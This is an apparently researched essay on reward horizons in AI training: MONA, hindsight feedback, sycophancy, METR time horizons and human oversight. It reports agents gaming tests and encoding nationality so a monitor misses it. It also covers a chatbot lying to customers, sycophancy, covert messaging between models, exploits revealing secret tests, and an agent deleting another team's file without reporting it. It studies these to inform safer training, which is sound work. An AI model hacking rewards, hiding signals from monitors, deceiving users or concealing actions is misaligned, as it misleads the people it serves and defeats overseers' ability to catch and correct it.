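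The first environment resembles the two-step example above. The agent received a basic Python problem and wrote ten tests. A fixed copy of the model scored each test for validity and correctness but ignored coverage. The agent then wrote a program and earned a score for the share of its tests that the program passed, minus a small penalty for length. The experimenters measured the programs' actual quality with ten to twenty separate tests per problem that were not used in training.

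The agent earned less measured reward with MONA than with ordinary training, but its programs did better on the separate tests. With both methods, the agent tried hacking strategies during training, but only ordinary training reinforced them. The experimenters ran each method ten times.

The hack developed gradually. After 300 to 400 training steps, both agents were writing better programs, but the ordinary agent's tests were already narrower. For a program that had to capitalise the first and last letter of every word in a text, all the ordinary agent's tests used a single word or an empty text, while the MONA agent's included whole phrases, single letters and a blank space. By about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing one trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it repeated a list that was already in order, then wrote a program that returned the list unchanged, while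 the MONA agent wrote one that sorted it. Later, the ordinary agent wrote programs that always gave the same answer.

Two features of the set-up encouraged the hack. The score for the tests counted only a tenth as much as the score for the program, so ordinary training did little to maintain the quality of the tests. The length penalty also favoured the program that did nothing. In addition, the experimenters told the model to act as a bad programmer, because it was already too good at these problems to show improvement, and they believe this affected what it explored. The experiment is therefore good evidence that ordinary training can produce this hack when step scores are incomplete, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in practice.

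In the second environment, the agent accepted or rejected invented loan applications. It first wrote a summary of each application that was supposed to leave out the applicant's nationality, and a separate model penalised any mention of nationality, even an indirect one. The agent then made its decision from that summary alone. The experimenters built the data so that the applicant's cash flow indicated the rewarded decision 70% of the time and nationality indicated it every time. The agent earned 1 for the rewarded decision and lost 1 for the other, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$.

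The ordinary agent exceeded this limit, although the penalties for mentioning nationality stayed near zero. To find out how, Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality on each application. The ordinary agent's score fell sharply, so its decisions depended on nationality. Its summaries never stated the nationality, but the agent had learned to convey it in a way that the monitor didn't detect. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made little difference to its decisions. Each method had five runs.

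The monitor's penalty was not needed to make the agent hide its use of nationality, although it had looked like the cause. In the April 2025 version of the paper, Farquhar and colleagues reported that they had accidentally reversed the monitor's score in one experiment, so the agent earned a reward for mentioning nationality. The ordinary agent still used nationality without mentioning it. The researchers think the model already tended to avoid the subject before the experiment, which shaped what it tried during training. A developer could get the same result by training a model to avoid stating something and later rewarding decisions that depend on it.

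The experimenters also tested whether the two steps were working together. They gave the agent's summaries to an untrained copy of the model, which then made the decisions. Early in ordinary training, the copy did nearly as well as the agent, so the summaries were influencing a reader that had never learned to interpret them. Later the agent did much better than the copy. By then it had learned to coordinate how it wrote and read the summaries, which makes the later strategy a clear case of multi-step hacking.

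A third language-model environment, about auctions, gave no clear result. Two agents bid against each other repeatedly, and the experimenters expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried several ways of cooperating, including signalling through their bids, but went back to competing, as they did under MONA. Farquhar and colleagues suspect problems with the training set-up. Still, the result shows that ordinary training doesn't reliably find every multi-step hack that would increase reward.

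### Horizons between one step and the whole task

A designer does not have to choose between one step and the whole episode. In an intermediate version, training counts the rewards for $M$ steps and uses approval for everything after that:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i}^{i+M-1} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r^I(s_j, a_j) + r^A(s_{i+M-1}, a_{i+M-1})\right]$$

Here $M$ is the number of steps whose rewards count, so $M = 1$ gives MONA. (Farquhar and colleagues number the steps slightly differently in this formula.) Unlike a discount factor, which makes rewards count less the further ahead they are, this version can give the nearest rewards full weight and excludes all rewards past the cut-off.

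In the pipeline, the documentation at step 12 becomes useful at step 15. If $M$ is 3, training adjusts step 12 using the rewards for steps 12, 13 and 14, so it misses that benefit. If $M$ is 4, training also uses the reward for step 15. Even when $M$ is 3, later rewards can influence earlier steps indirectly, through a chain of overlapping horizons. The rating for step 15 shapes how the agent behaves at step 14, and that behaviour affects the rewards used to adjust step 12. Farquhar and colleagues say this influence is hard to predict but probably milder than optimising for the later rewards directly.

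They studied these horizons in a gridworld, a simulated board with four squares on each side, two boxes, and a hole in one corner. The agent was supposed to push one box into the hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, but the agent could hack the task by blocking the camera's view with a box and then pushing both boxes into the hole. Each box added 1 to the reward and each move subtracted 0.01, with a limit of 50 moves. Over a whole episode, pushing in one box therefore earned slightly less than 1, while the hack earned at least 1.5.

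Blocking the camera uses up moves at first and brings a reward only when the second box falls, so an agent with a short horizon has no reason to do it. The experimenters calculated the approval for each action as its future value under a policy that pushed in only one box. With this perfect approval and a horizon of one step, the agent did what they intended. As they lengthened the horizon, it began to block the camera.

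The experimenters then added random errors to the approval to represent an overseer with poorer foresight. The agent failed more often at short horizons and needed a longer one to finish the task. Even with large errors, it performed well without hacking at some intermediate horizon. With no approval at all, it also needed a longer horizon to succeed, but it hacked less than with very noisy approval, so bad approval can be less safe than none.

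Larger boards gave similar results. When the experimenters changed the boxes so that the agent needed two or three of them to block the camera, hacking began only at longer horizons. For a real task, nobody knows how many steps the shortest hack takes, so a designer would have to choose a horizon with a wide safety margin. The experimenters could identify the good range of horizons only because they had the correct reward for comparison.

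Lengthening the horizon a little can make an agent worse both at the task and by the measured reward. Farquhar and colleagues constructed a small problem in which an agent looking one step ahead happens to take the best path and collects a reward of 91, while an agent looking two steps ahead chooses a path with a better second step and ends up with −91.

In another experiment, the gridworld agent started with a policy that always blocked the camera. MONA trained it to stop in about as many steps as it took to teach the intended behaviour from scratch. So besides keeping the agent from discovering the hack, MONA made a known hack less common, because blocking the camera earned less approval than the intended action.

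### Six ways to produce the approval

MONA's results depend on where the ratings come from. Farquhar and colleagues list six sources, roughly from safest to least safe. The table applies each one to the documentation that the pipeline agent writes at step 12.

| Source of the approval | How it would rate step 12 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves | The engineer asks whether the documentation would help them build the rest | Rejects good plans that the overseer couldn't carry out |
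| The overseer predicts how useful the action is, assuming the agent continues | The engineer asks whether the documentation would help the agent build the rest | The overseer can misjudge a single step |
| The overseer consults a stronger predictor | A prediction market estimates the final test score after this step | The predictor may foresee that a hack will work and not mention it |
| The overseer finishes the task, in a simulation or for real | The engineer takes over at step 13, and the final score becomes the rating | The agent may steer the overseer into completing a hack |
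| The agent finishes the task in a simulation | A copy of the agent completes the rebuild in a test system | Rewards any hack that works in the simulation |
| The overseer lets the real task finish and calculates the full return | The company waits for the hidden-data test | Is the same as ordinary training |

With the third source, traders might notice that the documentation sets up the use of the copied figures. They would then bet that the pipeline will pass the test, and the agent would get a high rating because of the hack. With the fourth, the engineer might read about the "reference cache", mistake it for a normal part of the system and use it. The pipeline would pass, and training would reward the agent for the documentation even though the engineer never intended to cheat.

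Farquhar and colleagues expect the second source to be right in many cases, and they used it in their two main language-model experiments. It is less restrictive than the first because people can often recognise a good plan they couldn't have made or carried out. It also lets the agent surprise the overseer, if the overseer can see why each step helps.

The experimenters also tested an approval based on outcomes in the loan environment. After the agent wrote each summary, an untrained copy of the model made a decision, and the experimenters used the score for that decision as the approval. The agent still optimised only one step ahead, but it learned to convey nationality in its summaries, and once again changing the nationality changed the decisions. The agent could learn how the untrained copy would react, even though it couldn't coordinate with its own later behaviour.

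This result rules out many of the cheaper ways to score steps. Monte Carlo estimates also come from having a model finish the task, so training myopically on them would still reward multi-step hacks, despite the one-step horizon. Training with a process reward model that learned from such estimates would have the same problem. To get the benefit of MONA, the company needs ratings that reflect the engineer's own judgement of the step.

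The company could train a model to imitate those ratings, but this raises other problems. *Act based approval directed agents for IDA skeptics* (2026) discusses two of them in connection with Christiano's original idea. (IDA is a training scheme that Christiano proposed later.) People can't evaluate the billions of plans a capable agent might consider, so the agent needs a learned substitute for the overseer, and the substitute's ratings may differ from the overseer's in unfamiliar cases. The substitute is also limited by what the overseer knows. If the agent is inventing a new technology, its best next step may involve a concept the overseer has never heard of, and neither the overseer nor the substitute can rate that step properly.

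That post is about agents that consult an internal model of the overseer when choosing actions, whereas MONA uses approval only as a training reward. Both problems still apply, and training can still exploit a learned scorer's mistakes. MONA stops the agent from spending several steps preparing to fool the scorer, but not from finding a single step that fools it immediately.

### A first test of learned approval

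In the gridworld, approval was calculated using the correct policy. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced this calculation with approval learned from examples. One simple classifier estimated the probability that an action belonged to an attempt with the intended behaviour, and another the probability that it belonged to a hack. The action's reward was the first probability minus the second.

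| Training | Hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, from the released data | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval, from the released data | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

Heath took the first two rows from results that the original team had released, so they are not an independent replication. They show how large the original effect was when a neural network replaced the exact calculation used for the main gridworld results. Heath did rerun a simpler version of the gridworld experiment.

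The third row is hard to interpret because the agent had barely trained. The pilot runs used between 768 and 3,072 training steps (1,536 for the best run), compared with about a million in the original, and most configurations had a single run. An agent that fails at nearly everything will also fail to block the camera, so the absence of hacking could mean that the approval was safe or that it was too weak to teach anything. Heath acknowledges this and says that longer training might either make the agent competent or bring back the hacking.

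Even a successful version of this test would depend on someone knowing which attempts were hacks, because the second classifier needs those labels for training. In the gridworld, a program can provide them by checking whether the camera was blocked. A company wouldn't have them in the cases MONA is supposed to help with, where the overseer can't tell which attempts are hacks. A more realistic test would train the scorer on ratings from someone who understood the task but didn't know about the hack.

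### When to accept a shorter horizon

MONA does not prevent hacks that fit into one step. In the coding environment, the agent could write a program that recognised each test and returned the stored answer. This takes no preparation at the first step, so a one-step horizon doesn't discourage it. If the pipeline agent can find the leaked figures, copy them and disguise the copying all within step 15, MONA depends entirely on the engineer noticing. A designer therefore has to keep steps small enough to judge, and also has to improve the ratings by other means.

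Agents trained with MONA will also usually score lower on the measure used for training, because ordinary training optimises the total measured reward and MONA doesn't. A company that compares two agents by that total will therefore tend to prefer the ordinary one. In the coding experiment, this comparison would have selected the agent that wrote worse programs. The company would again need a second measurement to tell whether the extra reward reflects better work. Sometimes it does, and in those cases a one-step horizon gives up good strategies that the overseer didn't foresee.

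The language-model evidence is also limited to two-step tasks. The gridworld allowed up to 50 moves, but its board was tiny and the approval was calculated from the right answer. Nobody can tell from these experiments whether an agent trained on an engineer's ratings would finish a 40-step rebuild. Small errors in the ratings might cancel out, or the agent might spend the whole episode taking steps that look useful but don't advance the rebuild.

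In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers not to train the systems of the time with MONA. They thought those systems were too weak, and their uses too low in stakes, to justify a loss of performance. Developers could still expect to notice and patch most reward hacking before it did catastrophic harm, so they should improve monitoring first. MONA was worth studying early because developers might no longer be able to catch reward hacking in time as agents became more capable.

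They made an exception for developers who can't accept even a low rate of disguised failures and don't trust the monitor to catch them all. They compared training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the most resistant bacteria alive. If a company penalises its agent whenever a scanner finds malicious code in its outgoing messages, the agent may learn under ordinary training to disguise the code at one step so that a later step still earns its reward. With MONA, the agent gains nothing by disguising the code unless the overseer thinks doing so is useful.

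Agents have changed since that advice was given. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that hacks have become more complex and involve more steps. In June 2026, METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had hidden exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. Such a submission helps the agent only through what the agent can do later, so it closely fits the definition of a multi-step hack. The review also describes OpenAI models that used an internal software system to pass messages to each other for more than two months during training. In July, OpenAI models attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on the tests they had been given.

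These incidents weaken the argument that developers can wait, which assumed that they would notice hacking in time. OpenAI discovered the use of its internal system only after a crash. Under MONA, leaving a message for another agent would earn a reward only if an overseer approved of leaving it. But training at that scale would need an enormous number of ratings, and no experiment has shown that MONA can produce agents of comparable ability.

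Little follow-up work on MONA appears to have been published, and Heath's pilot seems to be the main experimental addition. Rogero discusses three mitigations, none of which shortens the optimisation horizon: making tests harder to exploit, monitoring the model's written reasoning, and telling the model during training that hacking is allowed so that it doesn't learn to associate hacking with disobedience. A developer who wants to try MONA on a long task would therefore be doing much of the basic testing for the first time. They could start with a task whose hacks are already known, give both methods the same ratings, and compare the results on a test that neither agent can access.

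## What is lost when only the near term is rewarded

A short optimisation horizon stops training from reinforcing hacks that only work later, but it also stops it from reinforcing honest work with delayed benefits. People also often give high near-term ratings to replies that will serve them badly. If developers train mainly on what they can score quickly, agents may fall behind at work whose quality takes months to show.

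### Good moves that look bad

In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the board game Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to experts, who understood only after the game that it was brilliant. AlphaGo had first learned to imitate human games, then improved by playing against itself, rewarded only for winning. Farquhar and colleagues point out that no human overseer could have predicted how much Move 37 would help. Training AlphaGo only on experts' scores for each move would have made such moves rarer.

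A stronger judge might have approved of the move. AlphaGo contained a network that estimated who would win from any position, but it had learned from the results of finished games, so using it to rate moves would still have relied indirectly on outcomes. The same problem arises wherever an agent is better than any person, because a judge good enough to rate its moves before the outcome is known will usually have learned from earlier outcomes.

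Go also differs from most jobs in that winning is the whole aim, so a move that leads to a win can't turn out to be a way of cheating. When the reward might be wrong, a baffling strategy that scores well could be a discovery, or it could have led the agent into unfamiliar situations where the score no longer tracks quality. Farquhar and colleagues don't think people can be relied on to tell which has happened, or even to notice that they need to ask. They accept that their method, MONA, may lose moves like this one, and say that the loss is worthwhile only if bad surprises would do more harm than good surprises would help.

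Most good moves that look bad are more ordinary. Suppose the pipeline agent has working readers for the tills and the website by step 8, but the two readers number customers differently. The agent can patch over the difference or redesign both readers around one shared numbering. The engineer scores the code as it stands after the step, giving the patch 0.8 and the redesign 0.4, because the redesign leaves both readers broken for a while. Shared numbering then makes each of the next 20 steps a little cleaner, and the engineer scores each one 0.05 higher.

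The redesign loses 0.4 at first, then gains 1.0 in total from 20 later improvements. Training with a one-step horizon therefore favours the patch, and the redesign comes out ahead only if training counts at least nine later steps. Discounting can also cancel the gain. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, the 20 improvements are worth 0.395, just less than the initial loss of 0.4.

Deleting sales at step 7 produced the same pattern of scores as the redesign, a loss followed by gains, and the gains made up for the loss within two steps. A horizon long enough to reward the redesign would therefore have rewarded the deletion too. The algorithm receives only the scores, which don't distinguish an investment from a hack.

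Foresight approval recovers much of what a short horizon loses because the engineer can see the difference. An engineer who rates the redesign by how useful it is for the rest of the rebuild, instead of by how tidy the code looks now, might give it 0.9. If its usefulness isn't obvious, the agent can explain it. Plans are still lost when the overseer can't see their value even after an explanation. Nobody seems to have measured how many such plans there are in ordinary software work. I would guess there are few, since experienced engineers approve costly redesigns fairly often, and more in research, where the agent may have better intuition than the overseer.

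How much this matters also depends on how closely the parts of a long task are linked. Cotra (2026) argues in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that few long tasks are impossible to divide in the way that an hour spent fixing one stubborn bug is, where every action depends on everything before it. A project that takes many months may be closer to a bundle of shorter tasks. If so, an agent that has learned the shorter tasks could keep making progress on the project, and training would lose little by never rewarding the project's final result. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. Those two months would consist largely of decisions like the redesign, which look wasteful when the agent makes them.

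### Ratings that reward what pleases now

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons users press under a reply, along with changes to memory and to how recent the model's data was. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

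OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the sycophantic model. It did well on the standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but nobody flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, and no release test measured it. OpenAI went with the users' reactions and later called that the wrong decision.

Users give a thumbs-up to a single reply within seconds, long before they find out where the advice leads. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. That is plausible, but OpenAI presented it as an early assessment, and the episode is a poor test of timing because several changes went out together. The older reward signals had limited sycophancy even though they also rated replies without waiting for consequences.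 The testers who felt uneasy about the model hadn't seen the consequences either. The source of the ratings may have mattered as much as their timing.

### Judging advice after its consequences

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) changed only the timing of the feedback. They trained chatbots to advise people on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In each shopping conversation, the chatbot could see a table with the prices and features of three products. The customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, but had to ask the chatbot which products met it. The customer then bought one of the products or nothing.

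A larger language model played the customer and supplied the training preferences by comparing pairs of conversations. In ordinary RLHF, it judged them as soon as the customer had decided, while in the hindsight version it was first shown the simulated result, for instance that the television did not have 8K resolution. Each task had 10,000 training examples.

Liang and colleagues measured the real value of the advice separately. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that failed the requirement scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying £800 when the cheapest suitable television cost £600 scored 0.75.

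Their explanation of why timing should matter fits in two lines. Let $z$ be the customer's state of mind after the conversation, $s$ the facts about the products, and $U(s,z)$ the value the customer can expect, given those facts and whatever someone in that state of mind will do. The immediate and hindsight ratings are then roughly

$$V_{\text{immediate}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}[U(s,z)], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}[U(s,z)]$$

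The chatbot can change $b$, the customer's beliefs about the products, but not $P$, the simulator's account of them. Suppose none of the televisions has 8K resolution. If the chatbot says that the cheapest one does, the customer buys it expecting a value of 1 and gets −1. If the chatbot tells the truth, the customer buys nothing, and the expected and actual values are both 0. The lie therefore gets a higher immediate rating than the truth but a lower hindsight rating. Even if the simulator is wrong about the products, the chatbot gains nothing by misleading the customer as long as the simulator's errors don't depend on what the chatbot said.

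In the main shopping experiment, training on immediate feedback steadily raised satisfaction while the real value of the advice fell below zero. Training on hindsight feedback raised both. Liang and colleagues then had 200 people talk to two of the trained chatbots, using prepared replies. The participants rated the chatbots before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

| Training feedback | Rating at once (1 to 5) | Rating in hindsight (1 to 5) | Real value (−1 to 1) | Regret rate |
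|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

People could not tell the two apart at the time. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, people's initial satisfaction also did not correlate significantly with how good their purchase was. A company that trained this way would not have detected the problem from its satisfaction scores.

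The effect also appeared outside shopping. On a set of hallucination tests, where a higher score is better, the original model averaged 0.44, the version trained on immediate ratings 0.43, and the hindsight version 0.50. Differences on sycophancy were smaller but in the same direction.

The experiment is cleaner than the GPT-4o episode, but it was also designed to make immediate ratings fail. Customers could not check any of the hidden facts for themselves and had to rely on the chatbot. A rater who could see the product table would have caught the lie about 8K resolution immediately, so giving uninformed raters the facts is an alternative to having them rate in hindsight.

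### Why hindsight can bring the hacks back

Farquhar and colleagues warn against hindsight ratings, because multi-step hacking returned in their loan experiment when approval depended on outcomes.

The two groups mostly worry about different faults. The false claim about 8K resolution is a single-step hack, which MONA was not meant to prevent. The disguised copy of the test figures in the pipeline is a multi-step hack. An engineer who rates the documentation at step 12 after seeing a perfect test result will probably rate it too highly.

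Hindsight feedback is better when the agent's part is over before the consequences arrive and it can't affect how they are measured. This was true of the shopping chatbot, which gave its advice before the customer chose, and the simulator used facts that no reply could alter. If the agent keeps working after the rated step, as in a long coding job, foresight approval is better because the agent has time to shape the evidence used to judge it. Liang and colleagues also expect simple hindsight to be insufficient when consequences unfold over many stages.

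A designer can sometimes give the rater facts without revealing the result. If the agent reports at step 4 that the warehouse writes its dates day first, the company can ask the warehouse and give the engineer the answer before the engineer rates the step. That corrects a mistaken belief without telling the engineer whether the pipeline passed. The check is only as safe as its source, so a file that the agent could have edited wouldn't count.

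### Rewarding the conversation instead of the reply

Rewarding only the next reply can also train a model to answer when it should first ask a question. If someone asks for help writing an article and gives only the subject, a full draft looks more helpful than a question about who will read the article. Asking may save three rounds of rewriting, but a judge who scores only the next reply doesn't see that benefit.

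In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) rewarded each reply for its effect on the rest of the conversation. After each candidate reply, a language model playing the user continued the conversation several times. The reward combined the quality of the final product with a rating of how well the model had worked with the user, minus a penalty for length. Across document writing, coding and mathematics, the trained model averaged 18.5% better task performance than the baselines, and model judges rated it 46.3% more interactive. In a study with 201 people, it raised user satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time users spent by 10.4%.

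Those comparisons don't separate the benefit of a longer horizon from the benefit of extra training. The team also compared rewards on the document-writing task, where forward-looking rewards generally did better than rewards for the immediate reply. So a longer horizon seems to help when the user's needs emerge gradually.

This method is hindsight feedback with simulated consequences, so it can reward flattery if flattering the simulated user at one turn makes that user easier to satisfy at the next. It is somewhat reassuring that the study also used ratings from real people, whom the model had not trained against. But they rated a fairly short collaboration, and an article that reads well on the day might turn out to be a mistake to publish.

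### Skills that are slow to check

Ought feared that AI would become very good at whatever people can score in half an hour and remain poor at the rest. METR published some of the most relevant evidence on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update about its time horizon.

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Skilled people attempt each task against the clock, and the typical time of those who succeed becomes the task's length. Agents then attempt the same tasks, and a curve is fitted to show how an agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. In the original version, the probability $p$ of success on a task that takes people $t$ minutes follows

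$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

where $\alpha$ reflects the agent's ability and $\beta$ how quickly its success falls with length. The 50% time horizon is the $t$ at which $p$ is one half, which works out at $2^{\alpha/\beta}$. If $\alpha$ is 6 and $\beta$ is 0.6, that is 1,024 minutes, or about 17 hours. The same agent's 80% horizon would be under three and a half hours. Neither number is the time the agent takes, which the measure ignores.

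The tenfold annual growth in time horizons mentioned earlier means they double about every 3.6 months. The November update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

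In one of the judgement tasks, models had to design a new evaluation of AI systems. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, although performance has improved from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5. Presumably a design can reach that bar without being one METR would want to use. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

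*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% time horizons estimated from general benchmark scores with figures for real work inside OpenAI and Google. The benchmark-based estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a program has to be able to mark them. The ratios are rough because they compare an extrapolation from one set of tasks with results on quite different ones, and some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible for any agent.

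This pattern is consistent with reinforcement learning on checkable tasks having pulled coding and mathematics ahead, but it does not prove that training caused the gap. Designing a good evaluation requires knowing what METR already has and what it distrusts, and much of that may never have been written down for a model to learn. Tasks without a clear answer may also be harder for both models and people. The scoring differs too, because a program that passes its tests gets full marks even if it is badly written, while an expert can always find something wrong with a proposal. Isolating the effect of training would require comparing two copies of a model trained with the same computing power, one only on checkable tasks and the other partly on experts' ratings of judgement tasks.

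Long-horizon objectives would not necessarily close the gap either. The value of a research direction is an outcome, but it might take two years to appear. As with Ought's long-range forecasts, developers would have to rely on judgements of the work as it stands, so near-term feedback could be part of the solution, though it would have to be the expensive kind.

### How much weight the time horizon can bear

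*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyses METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks. METR's original formula assumes that each doubling of the time people need makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian estimated this relationship from the data instead, and found that difficulty hardly changes across tasks that take people between about 2 and 30 minutes. Increasing an AI system's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

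They did not dispute the exponential growth. Outside the flat stretch, the usual assumption held up fairly well, but they warned that it might fail again for tasks longer than the current maximum of about 30 hours. They also assumed that the tasks represent real software work, so their analysis can't settle Naam's complaint. In other fields the measure may not work at all. METR found only a weak link between human time and AI success on video-understanding tasks, and other researchers found the same across a broad range of economically useful work.

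They also found that an agent's repeated attempts at the same task all had the same outcome 83% of the time, compared with the roughly 60% expected if every run were an independent draw from the fitted curve. So rather than having an even chance at each task, an agent at its 50% horizon tends to solve some tasks every time and fail others every time, and how long a task takes humans doesn't predict which.

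The estimated growth rate is more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times, which METR's method treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves rose by 28–47% when the analysis accounted for failed human attempts, and a consistent error as large as the differences between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time could also be affected if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, but this has not been tested.

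The measure is evidence that agents are improving very fast at software tasks that a program can grade. It provides little evidence of how far they lag at judgement, because no comparable curve exists for judgement tasks. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify work to remain difficult to establish.

### Detecting the losses

An agent that has learned to avoid changes that set the work back at first will look diligent. In the pipeline, it would patch the same fault in five places and never propose removing the cause, and the engineer would see a series of good scores followed by a disappointing test. To find out whether the ratings caused this, the company can restart from points where the engineer scored a proposed redesign low, follow the redesign in some runs and the patch the engineer preferred in others, and compare the final results.

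Comparing the two approaches takes a lot of time. If 50% of the redesigned pipelines would pass and 35% of the patched ones, the company needs about 170 runs of each for an 80% chance of distinguishing the difference from luck. Starting from step 8, at five minutes a step, those runs take about 900 hours of agent time. Someone also has to read the successful runs, because a redesign might have passed by cheating. The company should keep the results out of the agent's reward, since including them would turn its ratings back into outcome rewards. It can still show the results to the engineer, who may learn which kinds of redesign they undervalue.

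A rating that falls over time is a sign that feedback is rewarding the system for pleasing people. To check for this, the company can ask the same managers to rate the new reports on the first day and again after a month of use. In the study by Liang and colleagues, ratings fell by 1.09 points for the chatbot trained on immediate ratings and barely changed for the other. Returned goods, reopened complaints and abandoned plans are also useful signs, since they don't depend on anyone's memory of being satisfied. Before release, a developer can test directly for sycophancy, as OpenAI said it would after the GPT-4o episode, and treat experts' unease as a reason to delay even when users are happy.

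An agent whose slow-to-check skills lag behind can write excellent code for a badly chosen project. To measure the lag, a developer could pair tasks that take experts about the same time, where a program can mark one and the other needs an expert's opinion. Experts would grade both without knowing whether a person or an agent did the work. A gap in performance between the two kinds of task at one point in training could have many causes. The choice of reward is the likely cause if the gap widens during training on tasks a program can mark, and narrows in a copy of the model that also trains on experts' ratings.

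## How the choice affects human oversight of long tasks

Besides scoring the agent's work, an overseer on a long task has to follow what the agent is doing, stop harmful actions before the agent takes them, and find out whether a good result came from good work. In the pipeline rebuild, the engineer needs to notice at step 7 that sales have gone missing, and at step 20 that the agent is about to overwrite a table. After step 40, the engineer needs to know why the figures match.

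A company that trains only on the hidden-data test doesn't need anyone to read the agent's steps, so nothing in the training keeps them readable. The agent may write thousands of lines in an order no engineer would choose, with no penalty as long as it passes the test. With step feedback, the company has to divide the work into pieces a person can judge. If engineers give low scores to steps they can't follow, they also train the agent to write readable ones.

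Step feedback makes it easier to review actions before they run, but doesn't guarantee that anyone will. An engineer can score a recorded step a week later, which is soon enough for training but too late to stop the step from overwriting a table. To prevent the damage, the harness has to hold the action until someone approves it. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a test by Gray Swan, an AI safety firm, in which an agent had to free up space in a shared cache. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and didn't report it. It would have earned full marks under a reward for free space, but a person asked to approve the deletion could have checked whose file it was.

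### How outcome reward can set an agent against its overseer

In a 2022 online exchange about AI risk, one participant argued that rewarding an AI agent for outcomes makes the agent and its overseer adversaries. Suppose a business uses an AI system to write code. The business could judge the code by reading it and asking the system to explain its decisions, or by running it, measuring the resources it uses and seeing what users report in the first hour. Running the code is an extremely useful test, and it becomes more useful as the system's abilities surpass those of the people judging it. Businesses will therefore feel pressure to rely on outcomes just as their own judgement becomes less adequate.

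A measurement can look good because the code works or because the people measuring it never see its problems. Training on the measurement rewards both equally. If some attempts happen to hide a fault and score higher as a result, training makes hiding faults more common, even if the system started with no wish to deceive. The loan agent that learned to convey nationality without stating it is a small example.

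The business could secure its measurements so well that only good code scores well. That would help, but people would have to keep defending the measurements against the systems they delegate work to. Using other AI systems to check the work may not solve this problem, because developers may have trained those systems in the same way.

Alternatively, the business could check again later, perhaps by talking to users directly. It could then label as bad the attempts that had misled it, and train on those labels. The system would learn either not to tamper with measurements or not to tamper in ways the later check would find, and both lessons fit the labels equally well. In this argument, that is a form of overfitting, because the business wants a system that does nothing bad but its training only penalizes bad behavior that someone eventually notices.

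A sceptic in the exchange replied that businesses would take the problem seriously because they would bear much of the cost. The sceptic compared a deceptive AI system to an employee who falsifies the accounts, which companies already spend money to prevent, and argued that no system would hide its tampering so well that nothing came to light. The response was that some tampering would come to light, but any fault common enough to hurt profits is also common enough to train away. When the complaints stop, the business can't easily tell whether it has removed the cause or only the visible cases. The participant who made the original argument loosely guessed a 40% chance that tampering would become a significant problem under roughly the training methods of the time.

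Events in 2026 support parts of both positions. When OpenAI discovered that its models had been passing messages through an internal system, it revoked their access, patched the flaws and continued training. Rogero reports that within days the models had found a new way to communicate through the same system. The company had noticed the problem and borne the consequences, as the sceptic expected, but its first repair removed only the visible fault. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intentions, 25 of them involving both overreach and deception. The list shows that such behaviour happens outside thought experiments, but not how often, since nobody knows how many cases went unnoticed.

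### Judging proposals before anyone carries them out

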